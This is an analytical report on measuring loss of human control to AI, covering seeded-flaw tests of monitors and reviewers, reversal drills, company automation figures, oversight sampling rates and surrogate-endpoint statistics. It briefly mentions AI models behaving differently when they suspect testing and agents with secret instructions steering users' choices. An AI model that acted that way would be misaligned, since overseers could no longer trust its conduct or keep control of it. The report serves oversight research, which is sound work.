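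Krueger suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews, and looking for several signs of disempowerment. One is that people become less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. A company could test this by asking staff to predict the AI system's decisions in 50 new cases. A good score would not be enough to show control, since staff may be able to predict decisions they cannot change. Having many options isn't enough either. In Krueger's example, someone given a remote control for the universe without an explanation of the buttons has not gained much power.

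Another possible sign is that people report feeling disempowered. Self-reports are easy to collect but unreliable. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced undergraduates, but the agents largely denied it. Boudreaux also expects that losing agency could feel like a convenience or a relief, in which case the people most affected might not complain.

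Krueger's remaining suggestion is to test whether people are rubber-stamping AI decisions, by sending them cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do.

### Seeded-flaw tests

In a seeded-flaw test, testers place known errors in the work under review and count how many the reviewers catch. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose two versions for companies that automate their AI research. In one, testers plant flaws such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, then count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. In the other, testers give senior staff flawed proposals and count how many the staff override. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Judging how much the agents influenced them would also require knowing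 how often people choose those options without the agents' advice.

Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but no company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. A single score for monitors and reviewers together could hide a decline in the reviewers' own ability to find failures. Suppose testers plant 200 failures. The monitors flag 180, and reviewers confirm 171 of these. The reviewers also find 1 of the 20 that the monitors missed, or 5%. The combined score is 172 out of 200, or 86%. If a better monitor flagged 196 the next year and reviewers confirmed 186, the combined score would rise to 93% even if reviewers found none of the other four.

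A measure of human control should therefore include a separate catch rate for people, with the monitors switched off for some of the tests. It also needs a large enough sample. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 flaws, the 60% estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take roughly 370 flaws.

Reviewers also need testing with their usual AI tools, because the tools can change how well reviewers perform. The Transmitter reports a comparison of 50 professional mammogram readers with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool.

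Reviewers may also be more careful when they suspect a test. The best evidence comes from airport security, where the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has long sent testers through checkpoints with hidden threat items. In 2019, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared covert tests run by local airport staff with tests that used the same scenarios but were run by teams with no connection to the airport. The outside teams recorded lower detection rates at passenger checkpoints in three consecutive six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the limit that TSA had set for reliable results.

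GAO's auditors saw how screeners might have known they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. A separate inspection branch of the agency took more care, telling airport managers only just before the tests began, testing several checkpoints at once, and leaving after the first round, before word could spread. A software company could likewise use outside testers, avoid reusing planted flaws, and compare their results with those of its own staff. It would also have to make the planted flaws resemble mistakes its AI systems really make.

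Even a well-hidden test covers only the failures its designers choose to include. The agency's local and outside teams had plans for 30 scenarios in fiscal year 2017. Only one used the expedited screening lanes, although the agency's own risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through them. Missing records can distort the results further. In 2016, GAO recommended that the agency ensure airports submitted complete results from the projected-weapon tests.

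A commenter on Krueger's post points out that institutions may fail to act after a reviewer correctly identifies a problem, because they respond slowly or worry about liability. Pistillo and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, the time from an AI agent's action until people fix the problem. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A sudden increase in flags could cause much longer delays, since a team that reviews 50 cases a week would need almost two years to get through 5,000.

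### Reversal drills

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to maintain the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. An organisation could test this with a reversal drill, in which it takes a task away from its AI system for a fixed period and records how much of the work people complete, how many errors they make and how long they need to get started.

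In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI system handles all 4,000 claims the company receives each day. When the company switches it off for a day without warning, staff settle 1,000 claims with the usual accuracy. In the same test a year later, they manage only 300. Staff have become much less able to take the work back, but the adoption figure has not changed because the system still handles every claim on ordinary days.

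A company could pass such a drill by keeping a small team trained for it, or it might pass because its staff could rely on banks and suppliers whose AI systems were still running. That help would disappear if many organisations had to withdraw their AI systems at once, so separate drills could make the economy as a whole look more resilient than it is. Drills also assume that the AI system hands over the work when told to. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models, like people, behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so an AI system's compliance in a drill is weak evidence that it would comply in a real withdrawal.

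### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, is the first large-scale measurement of disempowerment in AI use. It covers individual chatbot users, drawing on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause these problems.

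One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, including purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient, since a rating of "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe".

Severe potential was rare. The most common type, in which the AI system might distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as users acting on false beliefs or regretting messages the AI system had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

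About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason to distrust self-reports as a measure of control.

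The low rate for software does not show that programmers remain in control of their work. The researchers rated single conversations, so they could not observe a team becoming dependent on AI over several months. They also did not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needed that skill to perceive the world accurately or to act on their values. A programmer could get the code they wanted in every conversation while their company gradually lost everyone who could repair it. The researchers distinguish what they measured from the more permanent and structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

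### Doubts about the outcome

Some critics doubt that the outcome is likely. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, disagree about it and organise, so the process might branch or reverse. Whether he is right depends largely on whether resistance would still work once employers and governments needed people less. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would. Historical examples cannot settle the question, because employers and governments still needed people in all of them.

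Jedlička's argument also creates a problem for validation. He notes that a belief can change the situation it describes, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A published sector signal could have the opposite effect by alarming people enough that they prevent the outcome. Researchers who later compared the signal with the outcome would then record a useful warning as a false alarm.

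It is also unclear whether losing human control would be bad. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers gradual disempowerment potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is. It acknowledges that some versions could look like a utopia, where people flourish in a society managed by benevolent AI systems. Researchers could record a loss of control in such a society without deciding whether anyone was worse off. But if people ultimately care about how well their lives go, human control is itself a surrogate, and researchers would have to show that losing it predicts worse lives.

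*Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports the view that people never had control and so cannot lose it. This is a fair criticism of any definition that requires someone to be steering the whole economy, since nobody does so now. It is a weaker criticism of measuring change, because researchers could test how well people can correct errors and take work back from AI today, then repeat the same tests each year.

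Such tests would also make a single yes-or-no definition unnecessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but notes that a score does not determine how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. Separate measurements for payments, electricity, healthcare and government would preserve that information and show where losing control would do the most harm.

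### Intermediate outcomes, in order of closeness to loss of control

Several outcomes would be observable before people lost control of the economy. They are ranked by how strong the evidence would be, which is a judgement that no study has tested. Those near the top would probably appear later, leaving less time to respond.

1. **People cannot resume an essential service without AI.** A reversal drill or a real outage would reveal this. If the skills had already gone, training replacements could take years.
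2. **AI systems can settle high-stakes decisions without any human's agreement.** An organisation's rules show whose approval it formally requires, and flawed test proposals show whether the people who approve decisions are exercising judgement.
3. **People notice serious errors but cannot stop or undo them in time.** The useful comparison is between how long a correction takes and how long it takes for the damage to become permanent.
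4. **Reviewers miss most serious seeded flaws when they work without AI monitors.** This would show that human review no longer provides much protection if the monitors fail, although staff might still be able to switch the system off.
5. **AI systems exclude options that people would have chosen.** Independent shortlists could reveal this, but only if the people who draw them up still know enough to find good alternatives.
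6. **People rarely override AI recommendations and spend little time on each decision.** Boudreaux suggests tracking both, along with the range of decisions that AI systems make. A low override rate is ambiguous because the recommendations may simply be good.
7. **AI systems do a growing share of the work.** This is the easiest outcome to measure and would probably appear first, but it is compatible with people having more control than before.

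## Sector figures that could serve as the signal

AI companies already publish figures that could serve as a sector signal, mostly about their own programming and research. Pistillo and colleagues collect many of these figures in their report on "handoff", their word for delegating AI research and development to AI agents. They divide handoff into work, review and decisions. Work includes writing training code, and review includes checking another agent for errors or harmful behaviour. Decisions include choosing which research questions to pursue and approving steps that would be hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run or a model release.

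In their assessment, companies have handed off nearly all of the work and most of the review, while people still make the important decisions. The published figures are most plentiful for work and scarcest for decisions, which matter most for control.

### Code written by AI

As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at over 80% in May, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025.

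Such figures do not all cover the same code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experiments, while the 80% covered only lines merged into production. A graph that combined the two could show a fall that never happened. Figures from elsewhere are even harder to compare. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure, which covers only the company's own new code, alongside a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar. The respondents' estimates for 2025 averaged 42% and could include code that AI had "significantly assisted".

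The denominator is a bigger problem, because AI changes how much code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost all without Claude, and 800 in 2026. If 80% of the 800 were attributed to Claude, the remaining 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People probably didn't write all 160 by hand, since they include auto-generated code and some of Claude's lines that the company failed to attribute. But the share alone isn't enough to determine how much work people gave up.

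Some of the extra code may not be worth much. A post on Redwood Research's blog argued in 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Other work is useful but would not have been done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of error at Anthropic, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

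A more direct measure of control would be the share of code changes that still need a person to steer or contribute. This share could be high even at a company where AI writes most of the code, since an engineer can redirect an agent without writing a line. However, it would count a change the same way whether an engineer wrote half of it or corrected the agent once. It would also fall as agents improved and needed less help, even if the company kept the same rules about who approves a change.

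### Research led by AI

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale that Ho proposed for the research group Epoch AI in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. "AI leads" is AL4, where agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Over 90% of the work that Anthropic measured was at or above AL3, the level at which agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. None of it had reached AL5.

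*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the estimate. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

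A later version of Claude might grade more generously, which would look like further automation. Anthropic could check for this by having each new grader score the same set of old tasks and by comparing a sample of its grades with human ones. The AI-led share can also rise while people keep all their previous responsibilities, if agents take on many small jobs that nobody used to do. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised this objection to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs".

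Anthropic's 26% can include tasks that count as AI-led on its scale but still needed a person to correct them. If another company reported that 10% of its code changes needed no human steering or contribution, its figure would exclude such tasks. Comparing the two figures therefore would not show that Anthropic had automated more than twice as much.

The rise to 26% shows that agents make more of the small choices involved in carrying out a task, but not that they can authorise a release. Pistillo and colleagues read too much into it when they cite it as a sign that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. As they acknowledge in a footnote, people still supervise and approve AI-led work.

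The average can also hide how AI-led tasks are distributed. Suppose two laboratories each have four lines of research with 25 tasks per line, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks in each laboratory. Both would report 26%. In one, the AI-led tasks are scattered across all four lines, and people still do much of the work in each line. In the other, AI leads every task in one line and a single task elsewhere, so that line could soon run without people. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report levels for each type of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

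### Agent activity read by people

Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. A transcript is a record of what an agent did. The company does not publish the total number, but the monitors flag one or two in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million a week. The share that people read is then between

50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005% and 50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

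For OpenAI, they estimate that 0.001 to 0.01% of internal coding-agent runs reach a human reviewer.

These estimates cover only dedicated safety review, and Anthropic's covers only its most-used internal platform. They exclude everyday reading, such as an engineer checking an agent's code before accepting it. This reading could be substantial, though the volume of agent output makes it harder to keep up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents worked six hours for every employee hour by August, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

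A tiny share does not necessarily mean poor oversight. When OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, its agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read them full-time. But a computer had verified the proof, so nobody needed to read all that text to know the proof was correct.

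For most agent activity there is no such proof, and how people choose what to read matters more than the percentage they read. If one transcript in a thousand contained a serious problem, a random sample of 50 would include one or more of them only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>). Anthropic instead sends reviewers the highest-priority flags, so the usefulness of their review depends heavily on the monitors. The percentage would halve if agents doubled their activity and reviewers carried on as before. Researchers learn more from a seeded-flaw test, because the percentage would stay the same even if reviewers stopped paying attention.

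### Decisions made by AI

No comparable percentage exists for decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Anthropic describes an April 2026 project in which agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can make good research decisions. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and had Claude models propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. For another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was good, it rated the models'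 suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

These results measure how capable models are, not how much authority companies give them. A company could let a model with poor judgement approve its own experiments, or withhold that right from an excellent one. Pistillo and colleagues propose several measures of authority, including how much computing power agents can use on experiments without approval and which decisions the company reserves for people. They also want companies to disclose any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes decisions about large experiments but not about relaxing the monitoring of agents, so it would need additions to be used for measuring authority.

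### Saturation

The share of code written by AI was informative while it was climbing, because a firm at 80% was clearly at a different stage from one at 5%. Once the share is above 90%, it can rise by less than 10 points, no matter how much else changes. The numbers below are invented.

| Quarter | Code written by AI | Major research decisions made without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 0% |
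| Second | 94% | 10% |
| Third | 95% | 35% |
| Fourth | 95% | 70% |

If attribution errors can move the code share by two points either way, nobody could use it to distinguish the second quarter from the fourth, even though the company handed over most of its major decisions between those quarters.

Saturation also makes firms harder to compare. Suppose researchers fit a straight line relating some outcome to the signal across *n* firms. The standard error of the slope, which measures the uncertainty in the estimate, is approximately

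SE = σ / (*s*√*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the signal across the firms and σ is the scatter of the outcomes around the line. If *s* falls from 20 percentage points to 2 because every firm is near the ceiling, researchers need 100 times as many firms to estimate the slope equally well. A study that once needed 50 would need 5,000.

Tracking the remaining human share would not solve this. At Anthropic, the remainder includes auto-generated code and attribution failures, so part of it was never human work, and a fall from 10 to 5% may look more dramatic than it is.

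Ratios such as agent hours per employee hour have no ceiling, but they can rise without agents gaining permission to do anything new. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday as of November 2026, and that ratio could reach 57 just because computing became cheaper. Agents also don't spend all of their time working. Wilmers and colleagues found that Claude sessions at Anthropic spent around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

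A signal could therefore easily stop being useful before a three-year validation study ends. Anthropic's code share went from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months. Its AI-led share rose by about 25 points in six months and, at that pace, would pass 90% in late 2027. The share of work at AL3 or above, on the same scale, has already passed 90%.

### Requirements before any statistical test

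The problems above suggest five requirements a figure should meet before anyone tests it against an outcome. These requirements are a proposal, not an established standard.

1. **The definition is fixed and firms share it.** If the numerator, denominator or grader has to change, researchers should run both versions together long enough to link them. At present even the vocabulary varies. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists build its successors, whereas Anthropic reserves the term for AI that can do so fully autonomously. The companies also track different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. OpenAI's second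 report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) includes lines of code changed, experiments run and how researchers spend their time.
2. **The figure has room to move.** It should be able to rise or fall throughout the planned study, and it should differ between firms.
3. **The figure follows authority, not volume.** If agents doubled their output under the same rules, it should stay roughly where it was. If a company let agents approve their own training runs, it should change.
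4. **Outsiders can recompute it.** Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its measurements, but access alone may not be enough. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. METR (2026) had already criticised one in the company's February risk report for its sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions.
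5. **Other sectors have an equivalent.** Accountants and hospitals do not merge code, but they do approve accounts and treatments. Whether software is typical of those sectors is a separate question.

The third requirement eliminates most of the published figures, because each can change without any transfer of authority.

| Figure | Room to move | What could change it without a transfer of authority |
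|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by AI (over 90% at Anthropic) | Less than 10 points upwards | More low-value code |
| Research led by AI (26% at Anthropic) | Ample for now | A more generous grader, or a different mix of tasks |
| Agent activity read by safety reviewers (under 0.01%) | Almost none downwards | Growth in agent activity |

A more promising candidate would be the share of decisions on a fixed list that take effect without a person's approval. The list could include large training runs, releases and any weakening of oversight. Submitting deliberately flawed proposals could test whether the people who still approve decisions catch the flaws. Outsiders cannot yet calculate this share. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering mandatory "human review and approval of certain decisions", but the company has not said which ones.

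## Testing a surrogate within a single study

A figure that met these requirements would still need testing against an outcome. In the simplest test, researchers measure both the marker and the outcome in one randomised study. Statisticians have disagreed about how to analyse such a study since 1989, when the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate.

### Prentice's definition and criteria

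Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, called a marker a surrogate if testing whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid way to test whether it affects the outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the marker and *Y* the outcome, and let *f* stand for a probability distribution. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, express the definition as

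*f*(*S* | *Z*) = *f*(*S*) ⇔ *f*(*Y* | *Z*) = *f*(*Y*)

Under this definition, the treatment has no effect on the marker if and only if it has no effect on the outcome. The definition covers whether an effect exists, not how large it is, and it applies only to the treatments being compared.

Checking the definition directly would take many experiments. Researchers therefore use four criteria that they can examine in one:

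1. The treatment affects the marker: *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: *f*(*Y* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*Y*).
3. The marker predicts the outcome: *f*(*Y* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*Y*).
4. For someone who already knows the marker, learning which treatment a patient received does not improve the prediction of the outcome: *f*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*Y* | *S*).

The last of these criteria is the decisive one. If blood pressure met it as a surrogate for stroke, patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke whether they took the drug or a placebo. If the drug also raised or lowered stroke risk in some other way, the criterion would normally not be met.

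Prentice uses breast cancer screening to show how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. For that to work, screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without such a diagnosis, so "advanced" has to cover nearly every dangerous cancer. Screening must also make no difference to the death rate among women with the diagnosis, so the category has to exclude cancers that are less deadly when screening finds them. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet, and there may be no definition that satisfies both.

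He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. In a large trial that aimed to reduce blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol together, the improvements did not produce the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to show a benefit and may never fully make up for earlier exposure. Something similar could happen with delegation if a firm restored human review after its most experienced staff had left.

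### When the criteria match the definition

The decisive criterion matters because of how the marker links treatment and outcome. For a marker with several possible values *s*,

*f*(*Y* | *Z*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *f*(*Y* | *S* = *s*, *Z*) × *f*(*S* = *s* | *Z*)

If the decisive criterion holds, *Z* drops out of the first factor. If the treatment also has no effect on the marker, *Z* drops out of the second factor, so the treatment cannot affect the outcome. This proves one direction of the definition.

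The other direction is that a treatment which changes the marker must also change the outcome. When marker and outcome are both binary, the decisive criterion implies that

effect on *Y* = [P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0)] × effect on *S*

If the marker predicts the outcome, the bracket is not zero, so any effect on the marker produces an effect on the outcome. The criteria are then equivalent to the definition.

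The equivalence can fail when the marker has three levels. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) constructs an artificial trial in which the outcome occurs in 20% of patients with a low marker, 50% with a middle one and 80% with a high one, regardless of treatment. Of the 500 untreated patients, 50 are low, 300 middle and 150 high. Of the 500 treated patients, 150 are low, 100 middle and 250 high. The treatment has a large effect on the marker, but the 100 extra low patients offset the 100 extra high ones, so the outcome occurs in 56% of both groups. An oversight rule could likewise have a large effect on an indicator and none on the overall outcome rate if it made some firms more careful and others less.

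Prentice's definition is even harder to meet with continuous measures. Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004) proved in *Prentice’s Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* that, when marker and outcome are normally distributed, the definition holds only if the two are perfectly correlated after allowing for treatment. They also quote Prentice's later comment that he had proposed his framework partly to emphasise that early markers give direct information about later outcomes "only in very special circumstances".

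### Why a non-significant result proves little

To check the decisive criterion, researchers usually estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, before and after adjusting for the marker. If the adjusted effect is clearly different from zero, the marker fails. If it isn't, the marker may be a good surrogate, or the study may be too small to detect the remaining effect. Small studies are therefore more likely than large ones to make a bad surrogate look valid.

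Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, encountered this problem in a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine. The trial followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 6.9% of the men on the drug and 8.8% of those on placebo. Adjusting for cholesterol levels one year into the trial halved the drug's effect, from −0.26 to −0.13 on the statistical model's scale.

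The adjusted effect was not significant, so the data were consistent with the decisive criterion. But its standard error was 0.13, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.39 to 0.13. The data were therefore also consistent with cholesterol accounting for anything from all of the benefit (an adjusted effect of zero) to none of it (−0.26).

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the effect the marker accounts for. Let τ<sub>Y</sub> be the treatment's effect on the outcome and τ<sub>adj</sub> the effect that remains after adjustment for the marker. The part that disappears is τ<sub>Y</sub> − τ<sub>adj</sub>, and dividing it by the original effect gives the proportion explained:

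PE = (τ<sub>Y</sub> − τ<sub>adj</sub>) / τ<sub>Y</sub> = 1 − τ<sub>adj</sub> / τ<sub>Y</sub>

Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 10 points overall and by 4 points among patients with the same marker value. Then PE = 1 − 4/10 = 60%. If the treatment instead lowers the score by 10 points overall but raises it by 2 points among patients with the same marker value, PE = 1 − 2/(−10) = 120%.

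A true proportion cannot exceed 100%, but PE is 120% here because the change associated with the marker is −12 points and the total effect is only −10, since the remaining effect of +2 partly cancels the change. PE can also be negative, for instance −20% if the effect grows from 10 to 12 points after adjustment. Buyse and colleagues obtained a PE of 134% from real data when they examined time to progression of ovarian cancer as a surrogate for survival.

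Estimates of PE are also very imprecise, mainly because the treatment effect is in the denominator. When that effect is small compared with its standard error, a slight change in it can change PE greatly. In the cholesterol trial, PE was 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%.

Freedman and colleagues calculated that the treatment's effect on the outcome should be at least four times its standard error. Suppose a marker explains the entire effect, and the estimates of the effect with and without adjustment for the marker have a correlation of 0.9. A study with an effect of two standard errors would have a 39% chance of showing that the marker explains at least half of it. At four standard errors, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the marker explains at least three quarters is still only 25%. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers who already have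 such clear evidence about the outcome may not need a surrogate.

PE also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which PE is 50% on the log odds ratio scale and 73% on the excess relative odds scale. Often there is no strong reason to prefer either scale.

Researchers still use PE, but now often define it as the share of a treatment's effect that passes through the marker, which is known as mediation. Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, report that researchers typically accept a value above 80%, though there is no agreed threshold. Their method requires that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome, and that the model includes every common cause of marker and outcome. Randomisation does not guarantee that second condition. It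 makes the treated and untreated groups comparable as a whole, but treated patients with a given marker value may be quite different from untreated patients with the same value.

### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs recommended replacing PE with two quantities. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the marker:

RE = τ<sub>Y</sub> / τ<sub>S</sub>

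The adjusted association, γ, is a form of individual-level association that measures how closely the marker and outcome go together among patients who received the same treatment. In a linear model, PE = γ / RE, so PE depends on the treatment's effects as well as on this association. A marker could have a low PE because it predicts the outcome badly or because the treatment barely changes the marker.

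A trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease, illustrates the difference. The marker was losing at least two lines on a vision chart after six months, and the outcome was losing at least three lines after a year. The drug turned out to be harmful and roughly doubled the odds of both, with odds ratios of 2.01 for the marker and 1.93 for the outcome.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
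|---|---|---|
| Proportion explained | 45% | −30% to 435% |
| Relative effect (ratio of log odds ratios) | 0.94 | 0.20 to 3.15 |
| Adjusted association (odds ratio) | 18.5 | 8.9 to 38.8 |

Patients who lost vision early were clearly much more likely to have lost more vision by the end of the year, whichever treatment they received. But the interval for the relative effect is too wide for a useful prediction. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would narrow to between 0.73 and 1.20.

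Using even a precise relative effect to predict the results of a new treatment assumes that the effects on the marker and the outcome stay in proportion, so that halving one halves the other and a treatment with no effect on the marker has none on the outcome. Checking this assumption requires several trials, because a single study provides only one pair of effects.

### Principal stratification

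The methods above compare patients who ended up with the same marker value but may differ in other ways. Principal stratification avoids this problem by grouping patients by how the treatment would change their marker. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) traces its use for surrogates to a 2002 proposal by Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin.

Each patient has two potential marker values, *S*(1) with the treatment and *S*(0) without it. In one group of patients the two values are equal, so the treatment would not change their marker, and in the other group the values differ. The treatment a patient actually receives cannot alter which group they are in, because that depends on both values. Treated and untreated patients within a group are therefore comparable, as they are in the trial as a whole.

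A good surrogate should have causal necessity, meaning that the treatment does not affect the outcome in patients whose marker it does not change. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) describes a second condition, causal sufficiency, meaning that the treatment does affect the outcome in patients whose marker it changes by more than some amount. Both conditions refer to average effects within a group.

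Researchers see only one of the two marker values for each patient, so they generally cannot tell which group a patient belongs to. Adding more patients would not help, but additional assumptions can, and some are reasonable in particular cases. For example, if the marker is a breakdown product of the drug, it will be absent from every untreated patient, so *S*(0) is known. Researchers can then identify the group of each treated patient, but they still do not know how much treatment would have changed the marker in each patient on placebo.

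Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen said of estimating a vaccine's effect on people who would catch HIV with or without it, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which his team had used for the main analysis of a vaccine trial.

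Related methods have the same weakness. *A Reflection on the Impact of Misspecifying Unidentifiable Causal Inference Models* (Deliorman, Stijven and colleagues, 2024) examines a measure of how well a treatment's effect on a patient's marker predicts its effect on the same patient's outcome. The measure depends on correlations between potential values that nobody can observe together. In the paper's analyses of two data sets, models that fit the data equally well could give different results.

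### A hypothetical experiment with firms

The same methods could apply to an oversight rule, as in this invented experiment. Researchers recruit 400 firms whose AI systems make routine decisions and randomly assign half the firms to a rule that people must review most decisions. A year later, they measure the share of decisions that people review in each firm. For simplicity, this marker is high if the share is at least half. They then run a one-day reversal drill, which a firm passes if its staff can do enough of the work without the AI system.

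| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a high marker | 40 of 200 (20%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Firms with a high marker that pass | 32 of 40 (80%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Firms with a low marker that pass | 64 of 160 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All firms that pass | 96 of 200 (48%) | 112 of 200 (56%) |

The researchers could easily show that the rule affects the marker, since it raises the share of high-marker firms by 70 percentage points. A real rule would probably meet this criterion too, because it requires review. The marker also predicts the outcome, since firms with a high marker are 40 points more likely to pass, with or without the rule.

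The rule's effect on the outcome is harder to show. The pass rate rises by 8 points, but the standard error is about 5, so the increase could be due to chance. For an 8-point increase to equal four standard errors, the study would need about 2,500 firms. A real experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

The decisive criterion fails because, among firms with the same marker, those under the rule are 20 percentage points less likely to pass, a difference of more than three standard errors. The proportion explained (PE) is 1 − (−20/8) = 350%, which is not a meaningful percentage. The relative effect is 8/70, or about 0.11, but its interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.25, so a regulator could not use it to predict whether a similar rule would help.

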